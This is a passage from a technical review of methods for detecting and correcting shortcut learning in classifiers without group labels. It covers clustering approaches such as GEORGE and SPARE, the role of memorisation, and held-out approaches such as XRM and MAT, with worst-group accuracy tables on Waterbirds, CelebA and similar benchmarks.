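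On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where the shortcut is strong, the same deletion would mostly remove minority examples, because those are the hard ones. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used true group labels there and deleted the hardest examples only within the groups that have the shortcut. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, where they report 77.7% for Group DRO. The abstract's claim that the method needs no information about which examples have the shortcut applies only to weak shortcuts.

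An engineer with an unlabelled dataset has to decide whether to give the hard examples more weight or delete them. Just Train Twice might add weight to the examples that teach the network a weak shortcut, while deletion might remove the few examples that contradict a strong one. To choose between them, the engineer needs some knowledge of the shortcut's strength.

In related work, Fazla and Hashemi show that the difficulty scores commonly used to select training examples are unreliable when the data contain a spurious correlation, because one score mixes the difficulty of the core feature with that of the shortcut. They propose measuring the two separately. Mulchandani and Kim could measure core difficulty separately in CIFAR-10 because they had the images without the line, but shortcut-free images are rarely available in other datasets.

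### Shortcuts that emerge late

Theory still mostly covers shortcuts that a network learns early. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumptions behind many robustness methods tenuous, including the assumption that networks learn shortcuts faster than core features, but its own theorem concerns a case in which training favours the shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature, any model whose accuracy on new data is above zero but below perfect must rely on some shortcut, which they define broadly as any feature that misleads the model. Their analysis of training covers only shortcuts learned early, so it leaves out an unknown share of the shortcuts in that proof.

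The timing can also depend on how predictive the shortcut is at each stage of training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tested this with texture cues in artificial tasks, digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with textures laid over them. When the texture was highly predictive early in training, the networks often failed on images where texture and object disagreed. They did better when the texture was visible but less predictive. Lowering image quality was not enough if the texture still predicted the label.

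Further training on data with a predictive texture could quickly undo the improvement. A network can therefore learn the object first and the shortcut afterwards, for example when an engineer adapts an existing model to a new dataset. The model's mistakes from the first stage would not reveal a shortcut learned in the second, so the engineer would have to infer the groups again from the later data. By then the network already recognises the object, so its mistakes may no longer single out the minority examples.

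## Does clustering find the groups when the shortcut is not cleanly separated in the features?

When a network learns the shortcut and the core feature together, its mistakes are a poor guide to the groups, but its internal features may still distinguish them. If waterbirds on land produce different features from waterbirds on water, a clustering algorithm could tell them apart even when the network classifies both correctly. This requires the shortcut to account for enough of the feature variation within a class, and the groups to form clusters of a shape the algorithm can find.

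### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced a clustering method called GEORGE, which has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the class labels.
2. Take each training image's features from the layer before the output and compress them to one or two numbers.
3. Cluster each class separately.
4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

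GEORGE uses no group labels, even for validation, but its training settings for Waterbirds and CelebA come from experiments by Sagawa and colleagues that used group labels.

The case for step 3 is that a network's prediction depends only on its features. If two groups of the same class had identical feature distributions, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy implies some difference in the features. But it doesn't imply that the groups form separate clumps. If a network classifies 60% of the waterbirds on land correctly, the features of those 60% may be thoroughly mixed with the features of the waterbirds on water.

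To choose the number of clusters, GEORGE uses the **silhouette score**. For one point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 for a point in a tight, distant cluster and 0 for a point on the border between two. GEORGE fits between 2 and 10 clusters to each class and keeps the number with the highest average score. It then tries splitting each cluster into five and keeps the pieces that score better than before and are not too small, because Sohoni and colleagues had noticed that ordinary clustering often missed small clusters. The search starts at two clusters, so GEORGE divides every class, whether or not the class contains a shortcut.

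For step 2, GEORGE chooses between two kinds of compression, again by silhouette score. One is UMAP, which maps points to fewer dimensions while keeping neighbours close together. The other keeps only the "loss component", which measures how far an image lies on the right or wrong side of the decision boundary. GEORGE used the loss component on Waterbirds and CelebA, and Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering it amounts to picking the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. On these two benchmarks, GEORGE is therefore similar to Just Train Twice and depends on the shortcut in much the same way.

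The table gives the precision and recall of the cluster that best matches each group on which ERM does badly. U-MNIST is the MNIST digit dataset with 95% of the 8s removed, and the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions.

| Dataset | Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
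| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| CelebA, pretrained features | Blond men | 6% | 93% | 68% |
| U-MNIST | Digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| ISIC | Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |

The clusters reached these levels in every run, except for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and the biopsy group (70%). A cluster that contains 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land with a precision of 19% has about 268 images, so more than 200 of them are waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still rose from 63.3% with ERM to 76.2%.

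On CelebA, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for Group DRO with true groups. It did poorly even compared with Group DRO with randomly drawn groups. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from BiT, an image network pretrained on a very large collection of photographs, worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But BiT features gave worse results than the ERM network's own features on the other three datasets. They also had lower silhouette scores on every dataset, so GEORGE's selection rule would have rejected them even on CelebA, where they worked better.

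### Four groups in the plane

A small example shows how clustering can miss a shortcut that is clearly separated in the features. Suppose each photograph has two features, a core feature for the bird and a shortcut feature for the background. Waterbirds centre on $+4$ and landbirds on $-4$ along the core feature, while water backgrounds centre on $+2$ and land backgrounds on $-2$ along the shortcut feature. The centres of the four groups form the corners of a rectangle. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the shortcut feature, so the centres of the two backgrounds are eight standard deviations apart. The standard deviation along the core feature is $\sigma$, which may be larger because some birds are clearer than others.

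The k-means algorithm looks for the clusters that minimise the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Take the waterbirds alone, let $p$ be the share of them on land, and let $g=4$ be the gap between the backgrounds. Splitting them by background lowers the average squared distance by $p(1-p)g^2$. Splitting them into clear and unclear birds, through the middle of a bell-shaped distribution, lowers it by $\frac{2}{\pi}\sigma^2$. The split by background is therefore the better one only if

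$$p(1-p)\,g^2>\frac{2}{\pi}\,\sigma^2.$$

| Share of the class in the minority group | Largest $\sigma$ at which k-means prefers the true groups |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.51 |
| 20% | 2.01 |
| 5% | 1.09 |

At a minority share of 5%, as in Waterbirds, a core spread of 1.1 is enough to make k-means cluster the birds by clarity, even though the backgrounds barely overlap. This happens because a rare attribute adds little variance, however distinct it is. At a minority share of 1%, k-means splits the majority group in half even when $\sigma$ is only 0.5.

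For any $\sigma$ in the table, a **linear probe**, which is a linear classifier trained on the features with the true background as its label, would still get almost every image right. A Gaussian mixture model, which GEORGE normally uses for clustering, could also succeed because it can fit long, narrow clusters.

Next, suppose the network encodes the background as an exclusive-or of two directions, so that the two coordinates have the same sign for water and opposite signs for land. Of 1,000 waterbirds, 475 lie around $(2,2)$ and 475 around $(-2,-2)$, all on water. The 50 on land are split evenly between $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$. With two clusters, k-means separates the two large clumps and cuts each small one in half. Each cluster then has 5% land backgrounds, the same as the whole class, so weighting the clusters equally would not raise that share.

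A linear probe also fails. Each point has a mirror image on the opposite side of the origin with the same background, so reversing the probe's weights leaves its loss unchanged. The two sets of weights average to zero, and because the logistic loss is convex, zero weights give a loss no higher than either set. The trained probe therefore ignores both coordinates and makes the same prediction for every image.

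Asking for four clusters would isolate the four corners, which would be enough to balance the groups. But choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score would give the useless two-cluster split, because with a spread of 0.5 in each direction, the score is about 0.78 for two clusters and 0.76 for four. If only 2% of the waterbirds were on land, two clusters would score about 0.82, and the gap would be larger.

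The exclusive-or case probably matters less for the last layers of a network that relies on the shortcut, because the output layer is linear and can use the shortcut only if earlier layers make it at least partly linearly recoverable. The risk is greater for earlier layers and for features from a model trained on another task. Architecture also matters. Sohoni and colleagues found that the features of a small convolutional network separated the individual digits of U-MNIST well, while those of a fully connected network separated them much less.

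### SPARE

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, cluster a network's outputs after one or two epochs instead of its features at the end of training. Their method, SPARE, rests on a theorem about a wide two-layer network trained with squared loss. Each input is the sum of a core vector $v_c$, a shortcut vector $v_s$ and random noise, and the core and shortcut vectors are at right angles to each other. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. If every majority group has at least $K$ of the $n$ examples and every minority group at most $k$, then after $t$ steps the outputs for the positive class are roughly

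$$f(x)\approx\rho+\frac{2\eta\zeta^2t}{d}\left[\pm\frac{\|v_s\|^2(K-k)}{n}+\xi\right],$$

with a plus sign for the majority and a minus sign for the minority. Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\eta$ is the step size, $\zeta$ depends on the activation function and $\xi$ is noise. Strictly, the formula is a lower bound for the majority's outputs and an upper bound for the minority's, and it holds for nearly all examples. The term $\rho$ is the same for the whole class.

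The groups are separable when the shortcut is strong, the majority is much larger than the minority, and the noise is small compared with the gap between the majority and minority outputs. The core feature's average contribution is part of $\rho$, so it cancels when SPARE clusters one class at a time. Clustering can therefore succeed even when the error set is empty. For example, in the linear model with two features, equal scales and 95% agreement give a majority output of $0.95\eta$ and a minority output of $0.05\eta$ after one step. Both outputs have the right sign, so the error set is empty, but two clusters separate the groups perfectly.

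The core feature still affects the result through the noise, because a strong core feature that varies between images spreads out the outputs within each group. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues state the condition more strictly, adding that the shortcut should also be stronger than the core feature.

SPARE chooses the number of clusters in each class by silhouette score, then samples each example with probability proportional to $1/m^{\lambda}$, where $m$ is the size of its cluster. It sets $\lambda$ to 1 if the silhouette score is at least 0.9, and to 2 or 3 if it is lower. On Waterbirds, the two classes scored 0.886 and 0.758, and $\lambda$ was 3 for both. With $\lambda = 3$, a cluster one tenth the size of another is sampled 100 times as often, far more than is needed to balance them.

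The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues report. They use a different version of CMNIST with five classes and five colours, where 99.5% of the images in each class share a colour. UrbanCars has two shortcuts.

| Method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| GEORGE | 76.4% | 76.2% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 55.8% |
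| SPARE | 83.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Group balancing with true groups | 82.2% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 73.9% |

Better groups explain part of SPARE's lead over GEORGE. When Yang and colleagues ran Group DRO on SPARE's groups for Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.6%, 11.4 points higher than GEORGE's with the same training algorithm. But SPARE also beat balancing with the true groups on all four datasets. Since inferred groups can't be more accurate than the true ones, SPARE's sampling rule must account for some of the gain.

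On CelebA, SPARE's clusters followed gender more closely than hair colour, whereas the groups from Just Train Twice and EIIL mainly followed hair colour, which is the label. SPARE had to cluster the features before the last layer to get this result, because clustering the outputs gave lower worst-group accuracy, and making that comparison requires group labels. Joshi and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since SPARE lost about four points on slow shortcuts with one network and none with another.

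### Clusters that follow something else

Clustering does not distinguish variation that matters to the task from variation that does not. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the 7s into two clusters by handwriting style, and one often consisted largely of 7s with a bar through the stem. On ISIC, its clusters separated benign lesions with a brightly coloured patch in the photograph from those without one, and often also sorted the patches by colour. The patch is a shortcut because it should not appear in photographs of malignant lesions, but its colour is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

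Some unexpected clusters pick out images that the network classifies poorly, such as crossed 7s, of which it classified fewer than 90% correctly. In 70% of runs on ISIC, GEORGE isolated a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network was worse at recognising these lesions as benign. However, finding the cluster barely changed the AUC for this group, which was 0.875 with ERM and 0.876 with GEORGE. For lesions without a patch, even Group DRO with the true groups gave an AUC of 0.923, against 0.922 for ERM, so these images may be harder.

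SPARE's results are similarly ambiguous on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known groups. It split every class into one cluster on which the network was at least 99% accurate and another on which accuracy ranged from 9% (cats) to 64% (dogs). Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. They labelled the backgrounds in those two classes by hand, and SPARE's clusters recovered 92.8% of the minority images, against 85.4% for GEORGE and 82.6% for Just Train Twice. For the other seven classes, the second cluster could equally well be difficult photographs.

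Accuracy on minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. Every reported accuracy for that group is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests that the group has 26 test images and that three more were classified correctly.

The number of clusters matters as well. Sohoni and colleagues fixed it in advance on U-MNIST and got the following worst-group accuracies:

| Clusters per class | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
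| Worst-group accuracy | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.8% |

ERM reached 93.9%, so using 100 clusters was worse than using none. Too many clusters break the groups into fragments, and Group DRO then concentrates on whichever fragment has the highest loss. Mislabelled images cause similar trouble. A version of GEORGE modified to discard small clusters coped with them only when each class had fewer mislabelled images than images in its smallest real group. Sohoni and colleagues did not attempt the test on Waterbirds because its smallest group is too small.

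### Several shortcuts at once

Each UrbanCars image shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and the object (a fire hydrant or stop sign for city cars, a cow or horse for country cars) each match the label in 95% of training images. If the two match the label independently, both match in about 90.3% of each class, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

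Under the theorem behind SPARE, the shortcuts' contributions to the output add up. If they are equally strong, images with only the background wrong and images with only the object wrong get the same average output, so clustering cannot separate them from each other, although it may still separate both from the majority. If one shortcut is much stronger, the weaker one's effect may be too small to distinguish from noise.

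Yang and colleagues measured how far accuracy falls when one or both shortcuts in the test images don't match the class. The epoch is when each method inferred the groups.

| Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, epoch 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, epoch 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
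| SPARE, epoch 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

For Just Train Twice and EIIL, waiting one more epoch corrected the reliance on the object shortcut but increased the reliance on the background one. SPARE avoided this trade-off, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues calculate worst-group accuracy by subtracting the largest drop from the average accuracy. SPARE's average of 96.6% and worst-group accuracy of 76.9% imply a drop of 19.7 points, more than twice the 8.9 in the table. Even the larger drop is about half that of the next best method. GEORGE, which also clusters, improved on ERM by less than seven points, so clustering alone does not solve the problem of multiple shortcuts.

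### Comparing two datasets

GEORGE and SPARE look for the shortcut in a single dataset. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second one with a different mix of groups, such as a validation set or some unlabelled test data. Their method, GIC, trains a classifier on a network's features to guess the spurious attribute, and a class label and a guess together define a group. If $\hat a$ is the guess, $I$ is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another) and $\gamma$ is a weight, the classifier maximises

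$$I(y;\hat a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat a)\big).$$

The first term is larger for guesses that predict the label in the training data. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two distributions and is larger for guesses whose relation to the label changes between the datasets. It is zero for a guess based on the core feature, because that feature predicts the label equally well in both. When the comparison data have no labels, GIC replaces the second term with a lower bound that uses their features.

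Suppose two balanced classes have a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time in training. For a guess that follows the shortcut exactly, the second term is 0.49 if the shortcut agrees with the label 50% of the time in the comparison data, 0.09 at 80% agreement, 0.017 at 90%, and zero at 95%. GIC can therefore use a dataset whose group proportions differ only slightly from those in training, as Han and Zou propose, but the signal shrinks quickly as the two agreement rates get closer.

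GIC assumes that the shortcut's relation to the label differs between the two datasets and that the core feature's does not. It makes no assumption about which feature is easier to learn. More labelling errors in the comparison data, for example, would violate GIC's assumption by changing the core feature's relation to the label. The kind of classifier GIC trains must also be able to recover the attribute from the features, so a linear classifier would fail on the exclusive-or example. Han and Zou report that GIC finds groups with higher precision and recall than earlier methods. They also found that some of its disagreements with human group labels were systematic, with GIC putting similar-looking images in the same group.

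### Distances to class centroids

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) replaces clustering with a simpler geometric test. Its method, NSF, computes each class's average feature vector, or centroid, and marks an example as minority if it lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own. It then estimates where each class would be centred without the shortcut by averaging the means of its minority and majority groups with equal weight. Finally, it rescales the features to pull each class towards that centre and trains a new classifier on them. Li and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved by an average of 20% over ERM on four image and text tasks and a medical dataset.

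NSF relies on what they call the "strong spurious assumption", that a model becomes biased only when the shortcut is stronger in its features than the core feature. In their two-class theory, an example is $x=(Ba,\,y,\,\text{noise})$, where $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ are $\pm1$, $B$ is the shortcut's strength, and $a=y$ with probability $\rho$. The centroids are $C_y=((2\rho-1)By,\,y,\,0)$ and $C_{-y}=-C_y$, so

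$$\|x-C_y\|^2-\|x-C_{-y}\|^2=-4\,x\cdot C_y=-4\big[1+(2\rho-1)B^2ay\big].$$

For a minority example, $ay=-1$, and the difference is positive exactly when $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$. The same inequality determines whether the linear model with two features, a core scale of 1 and a shortcut scale of $B$, misclassifies the minority after one gradient step. The conditions match because the first step from zero weights moves the model in the direction that joins the two centroids.

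NSF therefore replaces an assumption about the order of learning with one about strength in the final features. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage when the core feature is easy to learn, such as colour in a colour-naming task. If no example in a class lies closer to another class's centroid than to its own, NSF leaves that class out when it learns the transformation, whereas a method that always removes simple features would remove the core feature. But in their model the core feature always matches the label. With noisy labels, a mislabelled image would lie near the other class's centroid, and NSF would treat it as a minority example, much as EIIL did on MCOLOR.

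### Sorting examples by difficulty in a tree

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji et al., 2026) keeps the shortcut-first assumption and builds it into the classifier, a neural classification tree that starts with one output per class. After a round of training, the tree sends correctly classified examples of each class to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch, then trains a new output for each branch and repeats. It predicts the class of the branch with the highest output, and that branch also indicates a new image's inferred group.

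The theory assumes that the first round's predictions match the spurious attribute with probability $1-\epsilon$. If the attribute agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, the minority share of the first error set is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

The share is 72% with $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the values Garg and colleagues use for Waterbirds. It drops to 32% at $\epsilon=0.1$ and 17% at $\epsilon=0.2$, so the hard branch becomes much less informative if the first round departs even moderately from the shortcut.

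In their experiments, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water, 73% of the blond men in CelebA and 84% of the digits with conflicting colours, but only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. These figures are recall, so they don't measure how many majority images also went to the hard branches.

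## What happens when the model memorises a small minority group?

A large network that relies on the shortcut can still classify every minority example in its training set correctly by memorising each one, but it keeps misclassifying new examples from the same groups. In Creager and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the ERM model labelled 100% of the training images correctly, yet its worst-group test accuracy was 60.3%.

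An error set built from a model that has memorised the minority group would be empty, but so would one built from a network that has learned an easy core feature and needs no repair. Distinguishing the two requires examples that neither was trained on.

### Why the network stops improving

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the failure in a small simulation. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and has five times the scale of the core feature, which always predicts the label. In one version, the input contains only the shortcut and the core feature. The model first learns the shortcut and gets the majority right. The loss on the minority examples then pushes it towards the core feature, and it ends up classifying new minority examples correctly.

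In the other version, each input also contains its own random numbers, much as every photograph has its own arrangement of pixels. The model again learns the shortcut first, but then uses the random numbers to fit the minority examples. Its training loss reaches zero, so no error remains to make it learn the core feature, and it fails on new minority examples.

In both versions, the model learns the shortcut first, and for a period its mistakes can be used to identify the minority group. The mistakes later disappear because the model learns the core feature in the first version and memorises the exceptions in the second.

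Bayat and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained by ERM on very many examples with a tiny penalty on the weights. Without the random numbers in each example, the model relies only on the core feature. With them, it labels every new example according to the shortcut, even if the shortcut agrees with the training labels only slightly more than half of the time. The proof requires enough random numbers that those of different examples barely overlap, and a shortcut large enough for the model to learn it faster than anything else.

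They also measured memorisation on Waterbirds. They scored each image by the probability the model gives its correct label when the image is in the training set, minus the probability when it is left out. Retraining the network once per image would take too much compute, so they approximated the scores. Under ERM, minority images had higher scores than majority images.

### Why larger models make it worse

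In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the model. An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. On CelebA, they widened a 10-layer network in steps. On Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features. They used the known groups to give each one equal total weight in the loss, because plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every size.

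| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit all training images | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Models that fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so someone watching only the average would have chosen the large models.

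Their explanation compares the squared length of the weights under two ways of fitting the training set perfectly. Their linear model has a core feature, a shortcut and many noise features. The noise features of example $i$ form a vector of squared length $s^2$, and with enough noise features the vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. Adding $\alpha$ times the noise vector of example $i$ to the weights changes that example's score by $\alpha s^2$, leaves the other scores almost unchanged, and adds $\alpha^2s^2$ to the squared length of the weights. Changing one score by $c$ therefore adds $c^2/s^2$ to this squared length.

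When a linear model can fit all its training data, long training with the logistic loss leads, up to scale, to the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin $yf(x)$ of at least 1. There are two simple ways to reach that margin:

- *Use the shortcut.* A weight of 1 on the shortcut gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of $-1$. Memorisation has to raise each minority margin by 2, so the total cost is $1+4n_{\min}/s^2$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples.
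- *Use the core feature.* If the core feature is noisy, some examples in every group fall short of the margin, and the model has to memorise those. The cost is at least $kn/s^2$, where $n$ is the size of the whole training set and $k$ depends on the noise.

The penalty for relying on the shortcut therefore depends on the size of the minority group, and it is lower than the penalty for relying on the core feature when the minority share is below about $k/4$. If the core feature alone would classify 84% of examples correctly, $k$ is about 0.46. With the group sizes in Waterbirds, the memorisation penalty is then $960/s^2$ for a model that uses the shortcut and about $2{,}200/s^2$ for one that uses the core feature. If the core feature would classify 98% correctly, $k$ is about 0.07 and the penalty for using it is about $360/s^2$, which is lower than the shortcut's. The minority share at which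 the two penalties are equal falls from about 12% to about 2%.

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem also covers models that mix the two features. It shows that a sufficiently overparameterised model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without noise features has an error of less than a quarter. But the theorem assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and Waterbirds has only about 19.

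In their simulations with 3,000 examples, 10% of them from the minority, the worst-group error of large models levelled off at around 55%, while the best small model reached 28.5%. When the groups were equal in size, the large models did better than every small one. Larger models also stopped doing worse when the shortcut was noisier than the core feature.

This argument is about where training ends, so it applies whichever feature the model learns first. It also differs from the account of Bayat and colleagues, in which the core feature has no errors and the model favours the shortcut only because the core feature's scale is small. A real dataset could have either problem. On Waterbirds, for example, a network may recognise the bird less reliably than the background even when the image is labelled correctly.

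Memorisation can also spoil the second stage of group inference. In the linear model, training to a perfect fit gives the same classifier whether or not the minority examples carry extra weight. Copying an error set 100 times would therefore eventually make no difference, even if the set contained exactly the minority groups. Discarding majority examples does change the result, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer examples to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the narrowest network trained on all of the data with group weights. Real networks train for a finite time, so extra weight can still help, as it did in Just Train Twice.

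### Where the memorised examples sit in the network

If a few units hold the memorised examples, an engineer might be able to find or remove them. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for such units in a 50-layer image network trained by ERM on Waterbirds. They ranked the network's channels, which they call neurons, by the size of either their weights or the loss gradient for each group. Then they set the top one, two or three to zero and measured how much each group's training accuracy changed.

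With the gradient ranking, accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups and by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups, the latter equal to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. With the weight ranking, zeroing three channels changed training accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points (six images) but test accuracy by only 0.3 points, as one would expect if those channels stored particular images. Landbirds on water did not fit this pattern, since zeroing the same three channels changed their training accuracy by 1.6 points and their test accuracy by 2.2.

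A more basic problem with reading this as memorisation is that, before any channel was removed, the network correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land in the training set, so it had not memorised most of the landbirds on water. You and colleagues picked models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which may have favoured a model from before memorisation was complete. Any disturbance would also change accuracy more for a group with many images near the decision boundary.

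They then fine-tuned the network to make its features agree with those of a copy that lacked the top 0.01% of neurons. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 80.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.0% to 57.8% on CelebA. Removing memorising neurons doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the fine-tuning also added image augmentation and a different loss function. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the gain on Waterbirds fell from 16.9 points to 7.3.

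In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) ran a more targeted test on CelebA. They took 100 images from the minority group, blond men, and 100 from the other groups. For each image, they removed neurons one by one until the prediction flipped, choosing neurons whose removal hurt the prediction for that image without hurting predictions on a reference batch. Images of blond men needed fewer removals. Dropping the neurons found for a single image of a blond man improved worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

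FairDropout is designed to confine memorisation to preassigned neurons. It splits the outputs of one layer into shared neurons, which every training image uses, and memorising neurons, of which each image uses its own fixed random subset. At test time, the network uses only the shared neurons. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was around 45% with the memorising neurons and around 80% without them.

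This is hard to reconcile with Bayat and colleagues' explanation. If memorising examples stops a network from learning the core feature, the shared neurons should not have learned it, because the memorising neurons were already fitting the exceptions. Perhaps the shared neurons had learned hair colour anyway and the memorising neurons were interfering with it. Or dropping neurons may have made the network answer "blond" more often, which would raise accuracy on blond men without reducing its reliance on gender.

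In a benchmark where no method had group labels, FairDropout reached 75.6% on CelebA and 77.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 48.3% and 71.2% for Just Train Twice. FairDropout is tuned by the accuracy of the worst class, which is a reasonable stand-in for worst-group accuracy on CelebA because the smallest group belongs to the rare class. Tuning matters, since raising the shared portion from 20% to 50% of the layer, with the other main setting fixed, lowered CelebA accuracy from 71.7% to 56.1%. FairDropout doesn't need to infer groups, but it assumes that the shared neurons will memorise little, which Nanfack and Belilovsky say needs more study.

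### Preventing memorisation with heavy regularisation

Engineers can stop training the identification model before it memorises anything, if they know when to stop. They can also make memorisation harder. FACTS (First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice), a 2023 method, trains the identification model with very strong regularisation so that it fits the shortcut and little else, then looks for groups in that model's features.

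A strong penalty on the weights should suppress memorisation first, because memorising an image reduces the loss on that image alone, whereas a weight on the background reduces it on thousands. For the same reason, the penalty would also spare a strong core feature, and the engineer would then be amplifying that feature instead of the shortcut. FACTS therefore still assumes that the feature that survives the penalty is the shortcut. This may not hold, since in Mulchandani and Kim's glasses experiment a heavily regularised model failed to pick out a weak shortcut that did real harm.

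### Predicting on held-out halves

Cross-Risk Minimisation (XRM), which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids asking a network about images it has trained on:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train one network on each.
2. During training, push both networks towards the shortcut by having each imitate the other's confident mistakes.
3. Have each network classify the half it has not seen, and record its mistakes.
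4. Use these mistakes to divide the examples into groups for a method such as Group DRO.

Memorising the waterbirds on land in one half of the data does not help a network classify those in the other half, so its mistakes there stay visible however long training lasts. Step 2 matters because an ordinary network with 60% accuracy on new waterbirds on land would misclassify only about 22 of the 56.

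Bayat and colleagues' method, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses XRM's held-out predictions without dividing the data into groups. While training a new classifier, MAT adds the logarithm of the calibrated held-out probabilities to the classifier's scores. If the held-out model gives a waterbird on water a 95% chance of being a waterbird, the new classifier starts with log-odds of 2.9 in favour of the correct class and has little left to learn from that image. If a waterbird on land gets only 10%, the classifier starts with log-odds of 2.2 against the correct class and has to find other evidence. MAT removes the added term at test time.

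The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Bayat and colleagues report. Only the method in the last row uses group labels, both for training and for choosing settings.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM groups with Group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

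These are strong results for methods without group labels, although MAT gains less than a point on CivilComments. Both methods still depend on the networks trained on the two halves relying on the shortcut. If the core feature is easier to learn, the imitation step reinforces that feature instead.

### Recording the loss throughout training

Fazla and Hashemi use the loss from every epoch instead of the loss at the end of training, when memorisation has hidden the difference between the groups. An image's average loss over training is an easily computed proxy for its memorisation score, because an image that the network fits late has a high loss for most of training.

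They first push a model towards the shortcut. After each epoch, they give an image with loss $\ell$ the weight $\exp(-\ell/\text{median loss})$. An image with almost no loss keeps nearly its full weight, an image at the median keeps 37%, and one at ten times the median keeps less than 0.01%, so the model has little chance to memorise images with high loss. They then freeze this model and train another, adding the logarithm of the frozen model's probabilities to the new model's scores, much as in MAT. The frozen model's average loss measures how hard the shortcut is in each image, and the new model's average loss measures how hard the core feature is.

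The last step is to choose a small training set. A clustering algorithm divides the images by the frozen model's losses. The method takes images from the high-loss cluster first and fills the remaining places from the low-loss cluster according to core difficulty. An ordinary classifier trained on 10% of the images this way had the following worst-group accuracies:

| Training data | Waterbirds | CMNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
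|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, classes balanced | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
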